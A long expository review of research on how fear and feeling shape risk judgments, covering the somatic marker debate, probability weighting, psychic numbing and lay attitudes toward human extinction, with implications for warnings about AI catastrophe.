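People can fear dangers that evolution did not prepare them for. Nuclear power got one of the highest dread ratings in the survey research, though our ancestors never encountered a reactor. At most, people may be slower to fear such dangers. Loewenstein's group suggests this lag, and mentions radon and global warming as cases where policy makers may need sacrifices that the public is not frightened enough to make.

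### Does feeling drive the choice?

Even if fear has causes of its own, it might not affect what people do. Loewenstein and colleagues tested this by asking 115 students to imagine discovering that their taxi driver was drunk and having to choose between staying in the taxi and walking five miles. On scales from 0 to 5, students rated their own worry if they stayed at 3.71 and the average student's at 3.16. They rated their own likelihood of getting out at 2.93 and the average student's at 2.39. Students who rated their own worry further above the average student's also tended to rate their own likelihood of getting out further above the average student's, with a correlation of 0.58.

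This fits the hypothesis but is weak evidence for it, because a student who thought others would underestimate the danger of the ride could give the same answers. The researchers report no rating of how dangerous the ride seemed, which they would need to tell feeling from judgment. Students may also like to think they are more sensible than average. And since the taxi was imaginary, they were only predicting how worried they would feel.

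A working paper by Eisenberg, Baron and Seligman comes closer to separating feeling from judgment. Generally anxious people preferred safer options when choosing for themselves, but their anxiety made no difference when they chose for a hypothetical other person. If they were cautious only because they overestimated the danger, they should have been cautious for the other person too.

Welch repeated the joke experiment with 62 students, but changed the feeling directly by showing about half of them two minutes of the horror film *The Shining* before they first decided.

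| | No clip (30 students) | Frightening clip (32 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Average fear of telling the joke (0–10) | 6.1 | 7.3 |
| Agreed a week ahead | 33% | 6% |
| Agreed on the day | 13% | 0% |

The clip contained no information about telling jokes in class, so the drop from 33% to 6% is hard to explain without appealing to feeling. But the drop was only from ten students to two, and the difference on the day was not statistically significant. The clip may also have made students expect the joke to go down worse. Fear would then have acted by changing their judgment, as the affect heuristic predicts.

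It is easier to show that fear influences a choice than to show that it overrides a person's judgment. The clearest cases of overriding are phobias, in which patients often avoid bridges or spiders despite knowing there is little to fear. But their fear is far stronger than what psychologists usually produce in a laboratory.

Good evidence is even harder to find for the radon pattern, in which people judge a risk to be serious but feel no fear and therefore do nothing. Flood insurance is hard to sell even with heavy subsidies, and Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that this is because floods evoke only faint mental images. But many people who do not buy insurance may simply underestimate the chance of a flood.

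### The Iowa card task

Patients with certain brain injuries seem to show the radon pattern. The neurologist Antonio Damasio based his *somatic marker hypothesis* partly on such patients. The hypothesis is that bodily reactions, or the brain's representations of them, mark options as good or bad and so help people choose. Its best-known test is a card game, which *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) describes in detail. A player starts with $2,000 in play money and turns over 100 cards, choosing one of four decks each time.

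| Decks | Gain per card | Loss per ten cards | Net result per ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $100 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C and D | $50 | $250 | +$250 |

In a 1997 experiment, Damasio's group stopped the card game after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask players what they knew about it. They also measured how much the players' skin sweated in the five seconds before each choice. Healthy players came to prefer decks C and D, and they sweated more before drawing from the losing decks, A and B. The group reported that both changes began before the players could say which decks were bad. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a low, central area at the front of the brain, did not sweat more before a risky draw and kept choosing A and B. Several did so even after they had worked out that those decks lost money.

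These patients knew the danger, showed no sign of fearing it, and behaved as if it did not exist. If they chose badly because they lacked fear, then people need feelings to act on their judgments. But fear doesn't always help. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that the patients would have beaten the healthy players if the decks with the big losses had also paid better overall.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, showed that healthy players know much more about the game than Damasio's group had thought. They had 40 undergraduates play it. Half answered the original study's broad questions about what was going on, and their results matched the original ones. The other half had to rate every deck, estimate its average result, and name the deck they would choose if they could use only one from then on. Each time the researchers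 asked, most of these players correctly named one of the two decks that had paid them best so far, and they named these decks more reliably than they chose them in play.

Healthy players' conscious knowledge is therefore enough for them to play well without an unconscious bodily signal. This knowledge could also explain the sweating, if players sweat because they know that a deck is bad. Maia and McClelland do not claim that players actually use this knowledge to choose, because a player who can report the right answer when asked may not have relied on it.

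The meaning of the sweat is also uncertain. In the original game, the bad decks had the most variable payoffs. Tomb and coworkers rearranged the cards so that the good decks did, and players then sweated more before choosing a good deck. Damasio's group replied that sweat might reflect a pleasant feeling in the new version and an unpleasant one in the old. If so, a player could not know from sweating alone which decks to avoid.

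Bechara and colleagues replied that their hypothesis concerns emotional signals, which may be conscious or unconscious, and does not require players to be ignorant of the odds. They relied mainly on the patients, who knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway. They asked why patients who had this knowledge did not sweat, if knowledge causes the sweating.

Maia and McClelland had already suggested that the injury could cut the connection between knowledge and both sweating and behavior. They also offered an explanation of the bad choices that doesn't involve fear. Decks A and B look best at the start, and one of them gives nine straight wins of $100 before the first loss, of $1,250. Patients with this injury have trouble abandoning a choice that used to pay, even when they can say that it no longer does. Fellows and Farah reordered the cards so that A and B lost their early advantage,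 and the patients then played about as well as healthy people. Maia and McClelland (2005) note that this is a problem for the somatic marker hypothesis, because patients who lack the markers should have done badly with either order.

Damasio's group argues that people also need an emotional signal to stop making a choice that has gone bad. Nobody has ruled this out, but if so, the patients' problem is breaking a habit, which is different from failing to fear a future loss. Bechara and colleagues also say that the hypothesis never depended on the card task, and that the main evidence is studies of patients' emotional reactions. Dunn and Lawrence, who reviewed the research, disagree and say the evidence comes largely from the task. Either way, the task is poor support for the claim that knowledge changes behavior through feeling. The claim may still be true, and Welch's film clip loosely fits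 it, but the evidence from these patients is too weak to support a theory of public warnings.

### Threat responses without felt fear

The claim that fear can arise before any evaluation is based largely on brain research by Joseph LeDoux and his coworkers. They found that sensory signals can reach the amygdala, a brain region involved in responding to threats, without first passing through the cortex, which processes them in more detail. Loewenstein and colleagues took this pathway as the anatomical basis for fear that needs no thought.

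In *Coming to terms with fear*, LeDoux (2014) rejects that reading. He argues that these circuits detect threats and control defensive responses, such as freezing or a change in heart rate, and that the conscious feeling of fear comes from different circuits. He says it was a mistake for him and others to use the name "fear system". People shown threatening images too briefly to notice them respond physically but report no particular feeling, even when told to look for one. Conversely, a woman with damage to the amygdala on both sides of her brain could still feel afraid. Scientific American's *On the Nature of Fear* describes a vigorous debate about LeDoux's view.

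If LeDoux is right, the direct path in the model leads to a bodily response, which may or may not come with fear. The driver who brakes on ice may brake because of a defensive response and feel fear at the same time or afterward. There would remain some evidence that feelings can arise without evaluation, because people injected with the drug procaine report panic for no reason they can find, though they are reacting to a drug rather than to a hazard they have perceived. LeDoux also accepts that conscious fear can cause people to act, so feelings could still lead to deliberate choices such as buying insurance.

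This correction matters little to the model's account of statistical hazards. People cannot sense radon, so a fast route from the senses to the amygdala cannot make them fear it. They can fear it only after understanding what they have been told about it, and the same is true of a forecast AI catastrophe. Their fear can still differ from their judgment of the risk, because picturing a harm is not the same as estimating its probability. The experiments on mental pictures and on delay support this without relying on claims about the amygdala.

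LeDoux's distinction changes how researchers should measure fear. As Loewenstein's group reports it, Breznitz's result rests on heart rate alone, so it might show only that the body prepares for an imminent shock. Monat's result is stronger because he also asked people how anxious they were. People's bodies can react to a threat while they feel no fear, so researchers studying whether a warning frightens people have to ask them what they feel as they receive it.

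## Why fear tracks possibility more than probability

A passenger who pictures a plane crash sees the same flames whether she thinks the chance of a crash is 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. If her fear comes mainly from the picture, it should be about as strong in both cases, even though the first flight is a hundred times as dangerous. Loewenstein and colleagues give this explanation for why feelings respond so weakly to probability, using the example of a lottery. Someone who imagines winning $10 million has much the same daydream at odds of 1 in 10,000 as at 1 in 10 million, but would imagine something very different if the prize were $10,000.

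In expected-utility theory, by contrast, halving the chance of a loss improves a gamble exactly as much as halving the harm.

### Waiting for a shock

Some of the most direct evidence comes from experiments, most of them in the 1970s, in which people waited through a countdown for a possible electric shock. The researchers told them how likely the shock was and measured their heart rate and how much they sweated. People who expected a stronger shock reacted more strongly. According to Loewenstein's group, the stated probability made no difference unless it was zero.

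A person who knows that no shock is coming can still picture one. The exception therefore shows that picturing an outcome arouses the body only if the person also thinks it could happen.

These studies have two weaknesses. They measured bodily reactions rather than felt fear, and the probabilities they compared may have been too close together to reveal much. Elliott's 1975 experiment, for example, compared a 50% chance of a shock with a certain one, as Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014) report in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*. That is only a doubling, so it tells us little about whether people would react differently to a 1 in 10 chance and a 1 in 1,000 chance.

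Weber and Hsee asked people the highest price they would pay for various risky investments and how worried they would be while waiting for the result. The prices depended on the probabilities of gain and loss, but probability had a smaller effect on the worry ratings, and that effect was not statistically significant. This is the pattern we would expect if fear depends little on probability. However, people were predicting their worry, and a significant result next to a nonsignificant one does not prove that the two effects differ.

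### The price of avoiding a shock

The best-known figures come from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001), in which people stated the most they would pay to avoid either a possible loss of $20 or a possible brief but painful shock. As the chance rose from 1% to 99%, the amount rose from $1 to $18 for the loss, but only from $7 to $10 for the shock.

Researchers describe such results with a *probability weighting function*, w(p), which converts a stated probability into the weight that it has in a decision. The idea comes from prospect theory, the main rival to expected-utility theory. In 1998 Drazen Prelec proposed this version:

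w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^g)

The number g measures how sensitive people are to probability. When g is 1, the weight equals the probability. As g falls toward 0, the curve flattens until every probability between impossible and certain gets nearly the same weight, about 0.37. An impossible outcome still has a weight of 0 and a certain outcome a weight of 1, so a flat curve jumps at both ends.

To estimate g from the prices, suppose that people pay V × w(p), where V is the price of avoiding the outcome when it is certain. Dividing the price at 99% by the price at 1% removes V:

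price at 99% ÷ price at 1% = exp(4.605^g − 0.01005^g)

Here 4.605 is −ln 0.01 and 0.01005 is −ln 0.99. For money, the ratio is 18, which gives a g of about 0.70. For the shock, the ratio is 10/7, or 1.43, which gives a g of about 0.06. Only the prices at 1% and 99% in the table come from the experiment; the formula gives the others, using these values of g.

| Chance of the outcome | Price to avoid losing $20 (g ≈ 0.70) | Price to avoid a shock (g ≈ 0.06) |
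|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $0.03 | $6.50 |
| 1% | $1.00 | $7.00 |
| 2% | $1.40 | $7.10 |
| 20% | $4.60 | $7.50 |
| 50% | $8.60 | $7.90 |
| 99% | $18.00 | $10.00 |
| Certain | $18.70 | $21.10 |

When the chance rises from 2% to 20%, the amount people will pay to avoid the money loss more than triples, while the amount they will pay to avoid the shock rises by about 6%. They will pay nearly the full amount as soon as a shock becomes possible. Similarly, Viscusi and Magat found that people would pay considerably more to reduce the risk of poisoning from an insect spray from 5 in 10,000 to zero than from 15 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, although the second change removes twice as much risk.

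The calculation summarizes the prices but does not test the theory, because with one unknown and one ratio it would fit almost any prices. Its result for money is sensible, since it implies that people would pay $18.70 to avoid a certain loss of $20. Its results for the shock are hard to believe, since they imply that people would pay $6.50 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of it and that the price would double between a 99% chance and certainty.

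It also assumes everyone has the same curve. Suppose three-quarters of people would pay $9 to avoid a shock whatever the odds, and the rest would pay $1 at 1% and $13 at 99%. The averages would again be $7 and $10, but nobody would have a g of 0.06, because most people would ignore probability and the rest would respond strongly to it.

### A failed replication

Rottenstreich and Hsee also had 40 people choose between $50 and a kiss from their favorite movie star. When the prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss. When they had only a 1% chance of getting the prize they picked, 70% did. A flatter curve for emotional outcomes predicts this shift, because a kiss keeps more of its appeal than $50 does when the chance of getting it is small.

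The result did not hold up when the Many Labs 2 project repeated the research in 2018. Among 7,218 people, 51% chose the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely, a tiny difference in the opposite direction from the original finding. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records this attempt as a failure and lists no others.

The kiss experiment should now count as very weak evidence. Its failed replication does not directly refute the shock prices, which concern a feared outcome and a different task, but the atlas lists no attempt to replicate those. The value of 0.06 is best read as an illustration of near-indifference to probability.

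### Fear, or trouble with the arithmetic?

Even if the shock prices are right, fear may not explain them. Anyone can work out that a 1% chance of losing $20 is worth about 20 cents, but there is no such calculation for a 1% chance of a shock. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010), in *Valuing Money and Things*, argue that this is why people are less sensitive to probability when the outcome is not money. An outcome without a number is hard to combine with a probability, whether or not it arouses feeling.

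If they are right, people should become more sensitive to probability once they have put a price on the outcome. In one of their experiments, people who had first said what an item was worth to them responded to probability just as they did with money. But the items were consumer goods, which arouse little feeling, so the experiment doesn't show whether setting a price would also make people more sensitive to the probability of something they fear.

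Pachur and colleagues developed a method for testing whether people treat the risk of a side effect like the risk of losing an equivalent amount of money. Students at the University of Basel said how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 drug side effects, such as insomnia or memory loss. They then chose between pairs of drugs with different risks, and between pairs of money gambles in which their own prices replaced the side effects. For example, a student who would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia might choose between a drug with a 15% chance of fever and one with a 10% chance of insomnia, and later between a 15% chance of losing 20 francs and a 10% chance of losing 25. If she weighed these outcomes consistently, she would make the same choice both times. In the first study, 40 students switched 46% of the time.

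Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, used the same method with 82 students and showed half of them their own price next to each side effect. Those students had the number that McGraw and coworkers say is missing, but they switched as often as the others. This is good evidence that the missing number does not fully explain the difference between side effects and money.

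It is weaker evidence for fear. The students rated how upset they would be if each side effect or loss occurred, which is an anticipated emotion, and nobody measured whether they felt afraid as they chose. The ratings also differed little, averaging 6.3 out of 10 for side effects and 5.7 for the matching sums of money. Suter and colleagues also found that students were less sensitive to probability for the more upsetting money losses than for the less upsetting ones, a difference that missing numbers cannot explain. But the upsetting losses were also much larger, typically 200 francs against 15, so the size of the loss, rather than feeling, might explain the result.

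Another limitation is that the side effects were imaginary. *Money does not stink* (2020) reports a study that used real unpleasant odors and also found that people took risks differently with odors than with money.

### Distorting the odds or ignoring them

People may not use the probability at all, whereas a flat curve implies that they use it but give it a distorted weight. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2002 that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is. He called this *probability neglect* and worried that it leads the public to demand laws against very unlikely worst cases.

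The simplest model of complete neglect is the *minimax rule*, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The student in the example above would choose the drug that might cause fever, because she minds fever less than insomnia. If she multiplied each loss by its probability, she would get an expected loss of 3 francs for fever and 2.50 for insomnia, and would choose the drug that might cause insomnia. With enough choices of this kind, researchers can estimate which method a person uses. The table shows the percentage of students whose choices best fit each method.

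| Study | Outcome | Weighs probabilities | Minimax rule | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pachur and colleagues, first study | Money | 60% | 5% | 35% |
| | Side effects | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| Pachur and colleagues, third study | Money | 73% | 21% | 6% |
| | Side effects | 20% | 76% | 4% |
| Suter and colleagues, no prices shown | Money | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| | Side effects | 29% | 31% | 40% |

In every study, far more students fitted the minimax rule when they chose between side effects. It is less clear how many ignored the odds. When Pachur and colleagues classified individuals, they compared minimax only with exact multiplication, so a student who used the probabilities but distorted them could easily look like one who ignored them. When they pooled everyone's choices between side effects, minimax and the use of distorted probabilities fitted about equally well.

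Suter and colleagues gave each student 44 choices of each kind, with probabilities from well under 1% to 98%, and fitted a distorted curve to each person separately. In this fairer test, minimax fitted only 31% of the students, and the largest group fitted neither model.

Pachur and colleagues also hid the information behind boxes on a screen and recorded which ones the students opened. When choosing between money gambles, students looked at outcomes and probabilities equally often, about 5.5 times each per choice. When the choices involved side effects, they looked at outcomes 4.5 times and at probabilities 4.0 times. People who had no use for the odds would be unlikely to look them up four times per choice. *Beyond Lotteries* describes an eye-tracking study in which 68 people paid less attention to probabilities the worse they felt about the worst possible outcome. This also suggests that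 attention to the odds declines gradually, rather than that people switch from using them to ignoring them.

Mukherjee's *dual-system model* treats each choice as a blend of two valuations. One multiplies outcomes by their probabilities, and the other depends only on how bad an outcome is and whether it is possible. When Suter and colleagues fitted this model to students' choices, the second valuation got a weight of 0.20 for money and 0.44 for side effects. That matches the idea that fear responds to possibility while analysis responds to probability. However, the model predicted the choices no better than the simpler models did.

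Sunstein's claim therefore holds best in its moderate form. People give less weight to probability when they care strongly about the outcome, and a minority may ignore it altogether. Pachur and colleagues point out that a communicator might try to draw attention away from small probabilities if people give them too much weight, but should make probabilities more prominent if people neglect them. One way to do this is to draw 1,000 small figures and color in the ones who would be harmed.

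All of these people were told the odds, which is unusual in daily life and different from learning a risk by experience. Hogarth and Kunreuther found that when people decide whether to buy a warranty without being told the probability of a breakdown, they do not think about that probability and talk about peace of mind instead.

### Two predictions for an expert's percentage

Warnings about AI often include a number, such as an expert's estimate that the chance of catastrophe is 2% or 20%. If fear depends on picturing the outcome and believing it could happen, we can predict how people will react to these numbers.

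The first prediction is that a percentage will arouse almost no fear, whether it is 2% or 20%, if the reader cannot picture the harm. A reader who cannot imagine how an AI system would kill anyone has no specific event to connect with the number. She may still believe the expert and raise her own estimate of the risk, because analytical judgment does respond to probability.

The second is that once people can picture a disaster and think it possible, a 2% chance and a 20% chance will feel much alike, even though the expected harm is ten times as great at 20%. A safety measure that cut the risk from 20% to 2% would bring frightened people little relief, and an expert who raised an estimate from 2% to 20% would hardly alarm them further. Their feelings should change most when they go from thinking the disaster impossible to thinking it possible. Plenty of people can already picture a hostile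 robot, but those who consider it science fiction are like someone who knows that no shock is coming.

Both predictions extrapolate far beyond the evidence. Participants knew what pain, fever or a sleepless night feels like, but nobody knows what a catastrophe caused by AI would feel like. The harms also affected only one person, and people's feelings may be different when the harm is on a vast scale.

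An experiment could test both predictions. Researchers would tell one group that the chance of a catastrophe is 2% and another that it is 20%, without describing what might happen. Two more groups would get the same estimates along with a concrete account of a catastrophe. Each person should see only one number, because anyone who saw both might feel obliged to rate them differently. Everyone would then rate how afraid they felt at that moment and how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Likelihood ratings should rise with the percentage, whether or not people had read the account. Fear should be low in the first two groups, and higher but about equal in the other two. If people who had read the account were clearly more afraid at 20% than at 2%, the second prediction would be wrong.

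## Why large death tolls arouse less feeling than single victims

A warning of human extinction is a warning of about eight billion deaths. Many psychologists think that large death tolls leave people numb. If people's feelings grew in proportion to the number of victims, even a small chance of so many deaths would be overwhelming.

Psychologists make three claims about feeling for victims, which popular accounts often merge. The *identified-victim effect* is that people care more about a particular victim than about a statistic. *Diminishing sensitivity* means that feeling increases with the number of victims, but more slowly than the number does. *Compassion fade* means that feeling decreases as the number increases, so two hungry children arouse less feeling than one. *Psychic numbing*, the weakening of feeling per victim as the number of victims grows, would follow from either diminishing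 sensitivity or compassion fade.

### Three curves

In *If I look at the mass I will never act*, an essay on why people ignore genocide, Slovic (2007) plots v(N), the value that people put on N lives. If every life counts equally, v(N) = N, a straight line. Slovic adds that a curve that gets steeper as N grows would also be reasonable, because very large losses threaten the survival of a whole community.

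For diminishing sensitivity, the usual formula is

v(N) = N^a, with a between 0 and 1

This formula comes from research on the senses. In some studies of brightness, a is about 0.5, so a light four times as intense looks only twice as bright. The table shows what the same exponent would mean for deaths.

| Deaths | Value if every life counts equally | Value if a = 0.5 | Value per victim if a = 0.5 |
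|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 8 billion | 8 billion | 89,443 | 0.00001 |

If the strength of feeling is the square root of the number of deaths, the first hundred deaths add 10 units of feeling. After 10,000 deaths, another hundred add only about 0.5, because the square root rises from 100 to about 100.5. Eight billion deaths would arouse about 89 times as much feeling as one million, although there are 8,000 times as many victims.

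Nobody has established that a is 0.5 for human lives. One set of answers implies a lower figure. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. If both results are worth the same grant, then reducing deaths from 15,000 to 6,000 has the same value as reducing them from 290,000 to 190,000:

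15,000^a − 6,000^a = 290,000^a − 190,000^a

This holds when a is about 0.24. But people may have judged only the percentages, which were 60% and 34%. Slovic describes an experiment in which students gave more support to an airport safety measure that would save 98% of 150 lives than to one that would save 150 lives. Saving 98% of anything sounds excellent, whereas 150 lives is hard to judge without a comparison. People who respond this way are reacting to a proportion, so their answers are weak evidence of how feeling depends on the number of victims.

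Even the preference for saving a larger share of those at risk is unreliable. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, recruited 4,799 people to repeat two other studies from the 1997 paper. They found this preference in both attempts at one study but the opposite in all three attempts at the other.

In compassion fade, compassion rises to a peak and then declines as the number of victims grows. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) suggest in *Compassion Fade* that the peak may come at a single victim.

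### A named child or a statistic

The best-known evidence for the identified-victim effect comes from *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007). The researchers paid people at a Pennsylvania university $5 to complete a survey and gave them a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph and short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Others gave statistics, such as that food shortages in Malawi were affecting more than three million children.

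In the first study, of 121 people, some participants read a short lesson on how individuals arouse stronger reactions than statistics do before deciding how much to donate. Without the lesson, donations averaged $2.83 for Rokia and $1.17 for the statistical victims. With it, the average for Rokia fell to $1.36, while the average for the statistical victims was about the same, at $1.26. In a later study of 159 people, adding the statistics to Rokia's story reduced the average donation from $2.38 to $1.43. The researchers concluded that analytical thinking weakens sympathy for one person without creating any for the many.

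People in the first study also rated how upset, sympathetic and touched they felt. These ratings did not differ significantly between Rokia's letter and the statistical one, so the study does not show that people gave Rokia more because they felt more for her. The letters also differed in several ways at once. Rokia's showed her face, told her story, focused on one beneficiary and promised that the money would go to her.

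Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, tried to isolate the effect of identifying a victim. In a laboratory game, people who had kept their money could give some to a player who had lost hers. They gave more if the researchers had already drawn that player's number than if the draw was still to come. In a fundraising experiment for the housing charity Habitat for Humanity, people gave more when told that a family "has been selected" than when told that one "will be selected", though nobody learned which family it was.

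Larger bodies of evidence give the effect much less support. When Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments in 2016, the average correlation between identifying a victim and helping was 0.05, so identification accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in helping. Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalyzed those results in 2023 and found signs that journals had selectively published positive findings. After they corrected for this, the correlation fell to 0.002. They also failed to replicate the Rokia study. According to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, they estimated that identification explained none of the variation, with an upper limit of 0.3%. FORRT's atlas lists no successful replication.

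### The photograph of Alan Kurdi

Outside the laboratory, a single victim can seem to matter a great deal. In September 2015, when the war in Syria had killed hundreds of thousands of people, newspapers around the world printed a photograph of Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Syrian boy who had drowned as his family tried to reach Greece. In the days that followed, daily donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees increased 55-fold, according to *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers*.

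In a 2017 analysis of the donations, Slovic and coworkers called the public's response short-lived, but some effects lasted at least a few months. *When neoliberals become activists* reports that people who had tweeted about the boy's death were more likely to express solidarity with refugees on social media ten weeks later. In Canada, where his family had hoped to settle, refugees became an issue in that autumn's election. Macklin and colleagues later surveyed Canadians who had privately sponsored refugees, and 83% said the boy's death had influenced them very much or somewhat, according to *(De)constructing Refugee Vulnerability*. Because the survey covered only sponsors, it would have missed people whose interest soon faded.

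The size of the response to the photograph is hard to reconcile with an average effect near zero in experiments. One possible explanation is that the photograph worked mainly by making people notice the war. Most people can ignore a war for years, and Google searches for "Syria" and "refugees" rose sharply after the photograph appeared. If this explanation is right, experiments would miss most of the photograph's effect, because everyone in them reads the letter, whether it describes a child or a famine. But the case has no comparison group, so nobody can tell how people would have responded to an equally prominent photograph of fifty drowned refugees.

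The money also went to a fund for refugees in general, so sympathy for one boy extended to other refugees. This differs from the experiment in which adding statistics to Rokia's story reduced donations.

### Does feeling fall after the first victim?

Västfjäll and colleagues tested compassion fade by asking Swedish students to donate to one, two or eight children, each identified by name and photograph. In the two experiments with real money, students could give up to 70 kronor.

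| Experiment | One child | Two children | Eight children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined donation, 208 students | 37.7 | 26.3 | – |
| Real donation, 168 students | 24.5 | 21.5 | – |
| Real donation, 107 students who each saw all three group sizes | 24.9 | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Imagined donation, 131 students | 31.8 | 25.9 | 20.0 |

Donations fell every time, but with real money they fell only a little. The drop from 24.5 to 21.5 kronor was statistically significant only on a one-tailed test. In the experiment with all three group sizes, the averages fit a power curve with an exponent of about −0.075. If that curve held, a million children would still attract about a third as much as one child. Three averages are too few to predict donations for a million children, but they give no sign that compassion collapses.

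The decline may also depend more on how people see a group than on its size. When the researchers showed the children together in one photograph and called them a family, students offered 32.9 kronor for two children and 32.1 for eight, about as much as for one child.

The researchers measured both giving and feelings, mostly pleasant ones. They asked students how good they felt about donating and recorded activity in a cheek muscle used in smiling. Both measures were lower when there were more children, but activity in a muscle associated with negative feeling did not fall. The experiments therefore suggest that people get less pleasure from helping a larger group, but not that they are less upset by its suffering.

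*Helping one or helping many?* (Butts and colleagues, 2019) combined 41 studies with 13,259 participants and found that people were less willing to help larger groups. They also expected helping a larger group to feel less good and make less difference. Group size had no significant effect on empathetic concern, the feeling for the victims themselves.

Other experiments found no decline. Kogut and Ritov had reported that Israelis gave far more to save one sick child than to save a group of eight, but when other researchers repeated one of their experiments with 1,835 Americans, distress, sympathy and hypothetical donations were about the same for one child as for eight. In *The elusive power of the individual victim*, Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018) also found no difference between appeals for one victim and for many.

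Large disasters are also hard to reconcile with compassion fade. Private donations after the 2004 Asian tsunami exceeded $1 billion, and *Perceived human and material costs of disasters as drivers of donations* (Zagefka, 2021) notes that large disasters seem to attract more money than smaller ones. Västfjäll and colleagues reply that such disasters come with vivid coverage and many stories about individuals, and that the donations are small relative to the damage. Hurricane Katrina attracted more than $4 billion but cost more than $250 billion. That comparison supports diminishing sensitivity but not a decline, since people gave more for a larger disaster, though not in proportion to its size.

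People also respond differently when they can compare the options. Kogut and Ritov asked people to choose between helping one of the eight children and helping the other seven, and 69% chose the seven. On the crowdfunding site GoFundMe, where donors see many appeals side by side, each additional victim adds less to the money raised than the one before.

Of the three claims, only diminishing sensitivity is well supported. Even the failures to replicate compassion fade support it, because people who give the same amount for eight children as for one give an eighth as much per child. The identified-victim effect is close to zero on average, though a famous case can still have a powerful effect. Compassion fade may reduce giving under some conditions, but there is little evidence that it reduces sympathy.

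Even diminishing sensitivity is better established for giving than for feeling. Someone with $5 to donate who would give $3 for one child cannot give eight times as much for eight, and someone who rates her sadness at 3 out of 5 for one death cannot report being a thousand times sadder about a thousand deaths. Limited money and limited rating scales must cause some of the flattening, so these experiments cannot determine the value of a.

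### When everyone dies

Extinction would be more than the largest possible death toll, because it would also end the species. The philosopher Derek Parfit proposed a thought experiment to separate these two harms, and Schubert, Caviola and Faber adapted it in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead. They counted anyone who chose the second difference as judging extinction uniquely bad.

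| Version of the question | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

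The low figures for the public in the first row can be explained without psychic numbing. If every life counts equally, the first 80% of deaths are four times as bad as the last 20%. With an exponent of 0.5, they are about eight and a half times as bad. Either way, a person who counts only the dead will not find extinction uniquely bad. To find it so, she has to count something else, such as the people who would otherwise have been born. The reminder and the happy future led many more people to do that.

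Schubert and colleagues think people overlook the future that extinction would prevent partly because they feel so strongly for the immediate victims. To weaken that feeling, they asked some participants about zebras instead of humans, and others about people being sterilized instead of killed. More people then judged extinction uniquely bad, although the effect of sterilization was not statistically significant in the American sample. If they are right, the problem is strong sympathy for people alive now rather than numbness. However, they did not measure sympathy, and people may have responded differently to zebras because they value them mainly as a species.

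Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggested a different explanation in a 2008 essay on biases in judging global risks. He argued that talk of extinction prompts a separate, detached way of thinking. He gave the example of people who would never hurt a child but who hear that humanity might die out and say that perhaps the species does not deserve to survive. If he is right, the curve would break at extinction, which would arouse a different kind of response from even 500 million deaths. Yudkowsky relied on observation rather than an experiment. A proper test would compare people's feelings when they read about extinction with their feelings when they read about a disaster that kills hundreds of millions.

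Surveys suggest that such detachment is a minority response. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked Americans and Chinese whether extinction in the next 100 years would be good or bad. In each of three samples, 66% to 70% said bad, 7% to 9% said good, and 21% to 27% said neither. Those who answered "neither" may be detached, or they may hold a considered view that painless extinction harms nobody.

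People called extinction bad but did not treat it as urgent. Americans ranked preventing it sixth among eight goals for society, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Yet they did not consider it remote. In one American sample, the median estimate of the probability of extinction this century was 5%, but the median respondent said the probability would have to reach 30% before preventing it became society's highest priority. The corresponding Chinese medians were 15% and 40%.

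Coleman and colleagues then tried to make the scale of extinction clearer. They asked some people how likely the death of a city of one million would have to be before it became the top priority, and then asked the same question about all of humanity. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but did not change how people divided resources between extinction and problems such as healthcare. Training people for 10 to 15 minutes to multiply probabilities by consequences did not change this division either, and it lowered their median estimate of the probability of extinction from 12% to 5%.

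These priorities therefore do not seem to depend much on the numbers people report. Feeling could explain this, but the researchers did not measure it. People may also have thought they owe more to the sick and poor today, or that extra money would do little to prevent extinction.

### Sympathy and fear

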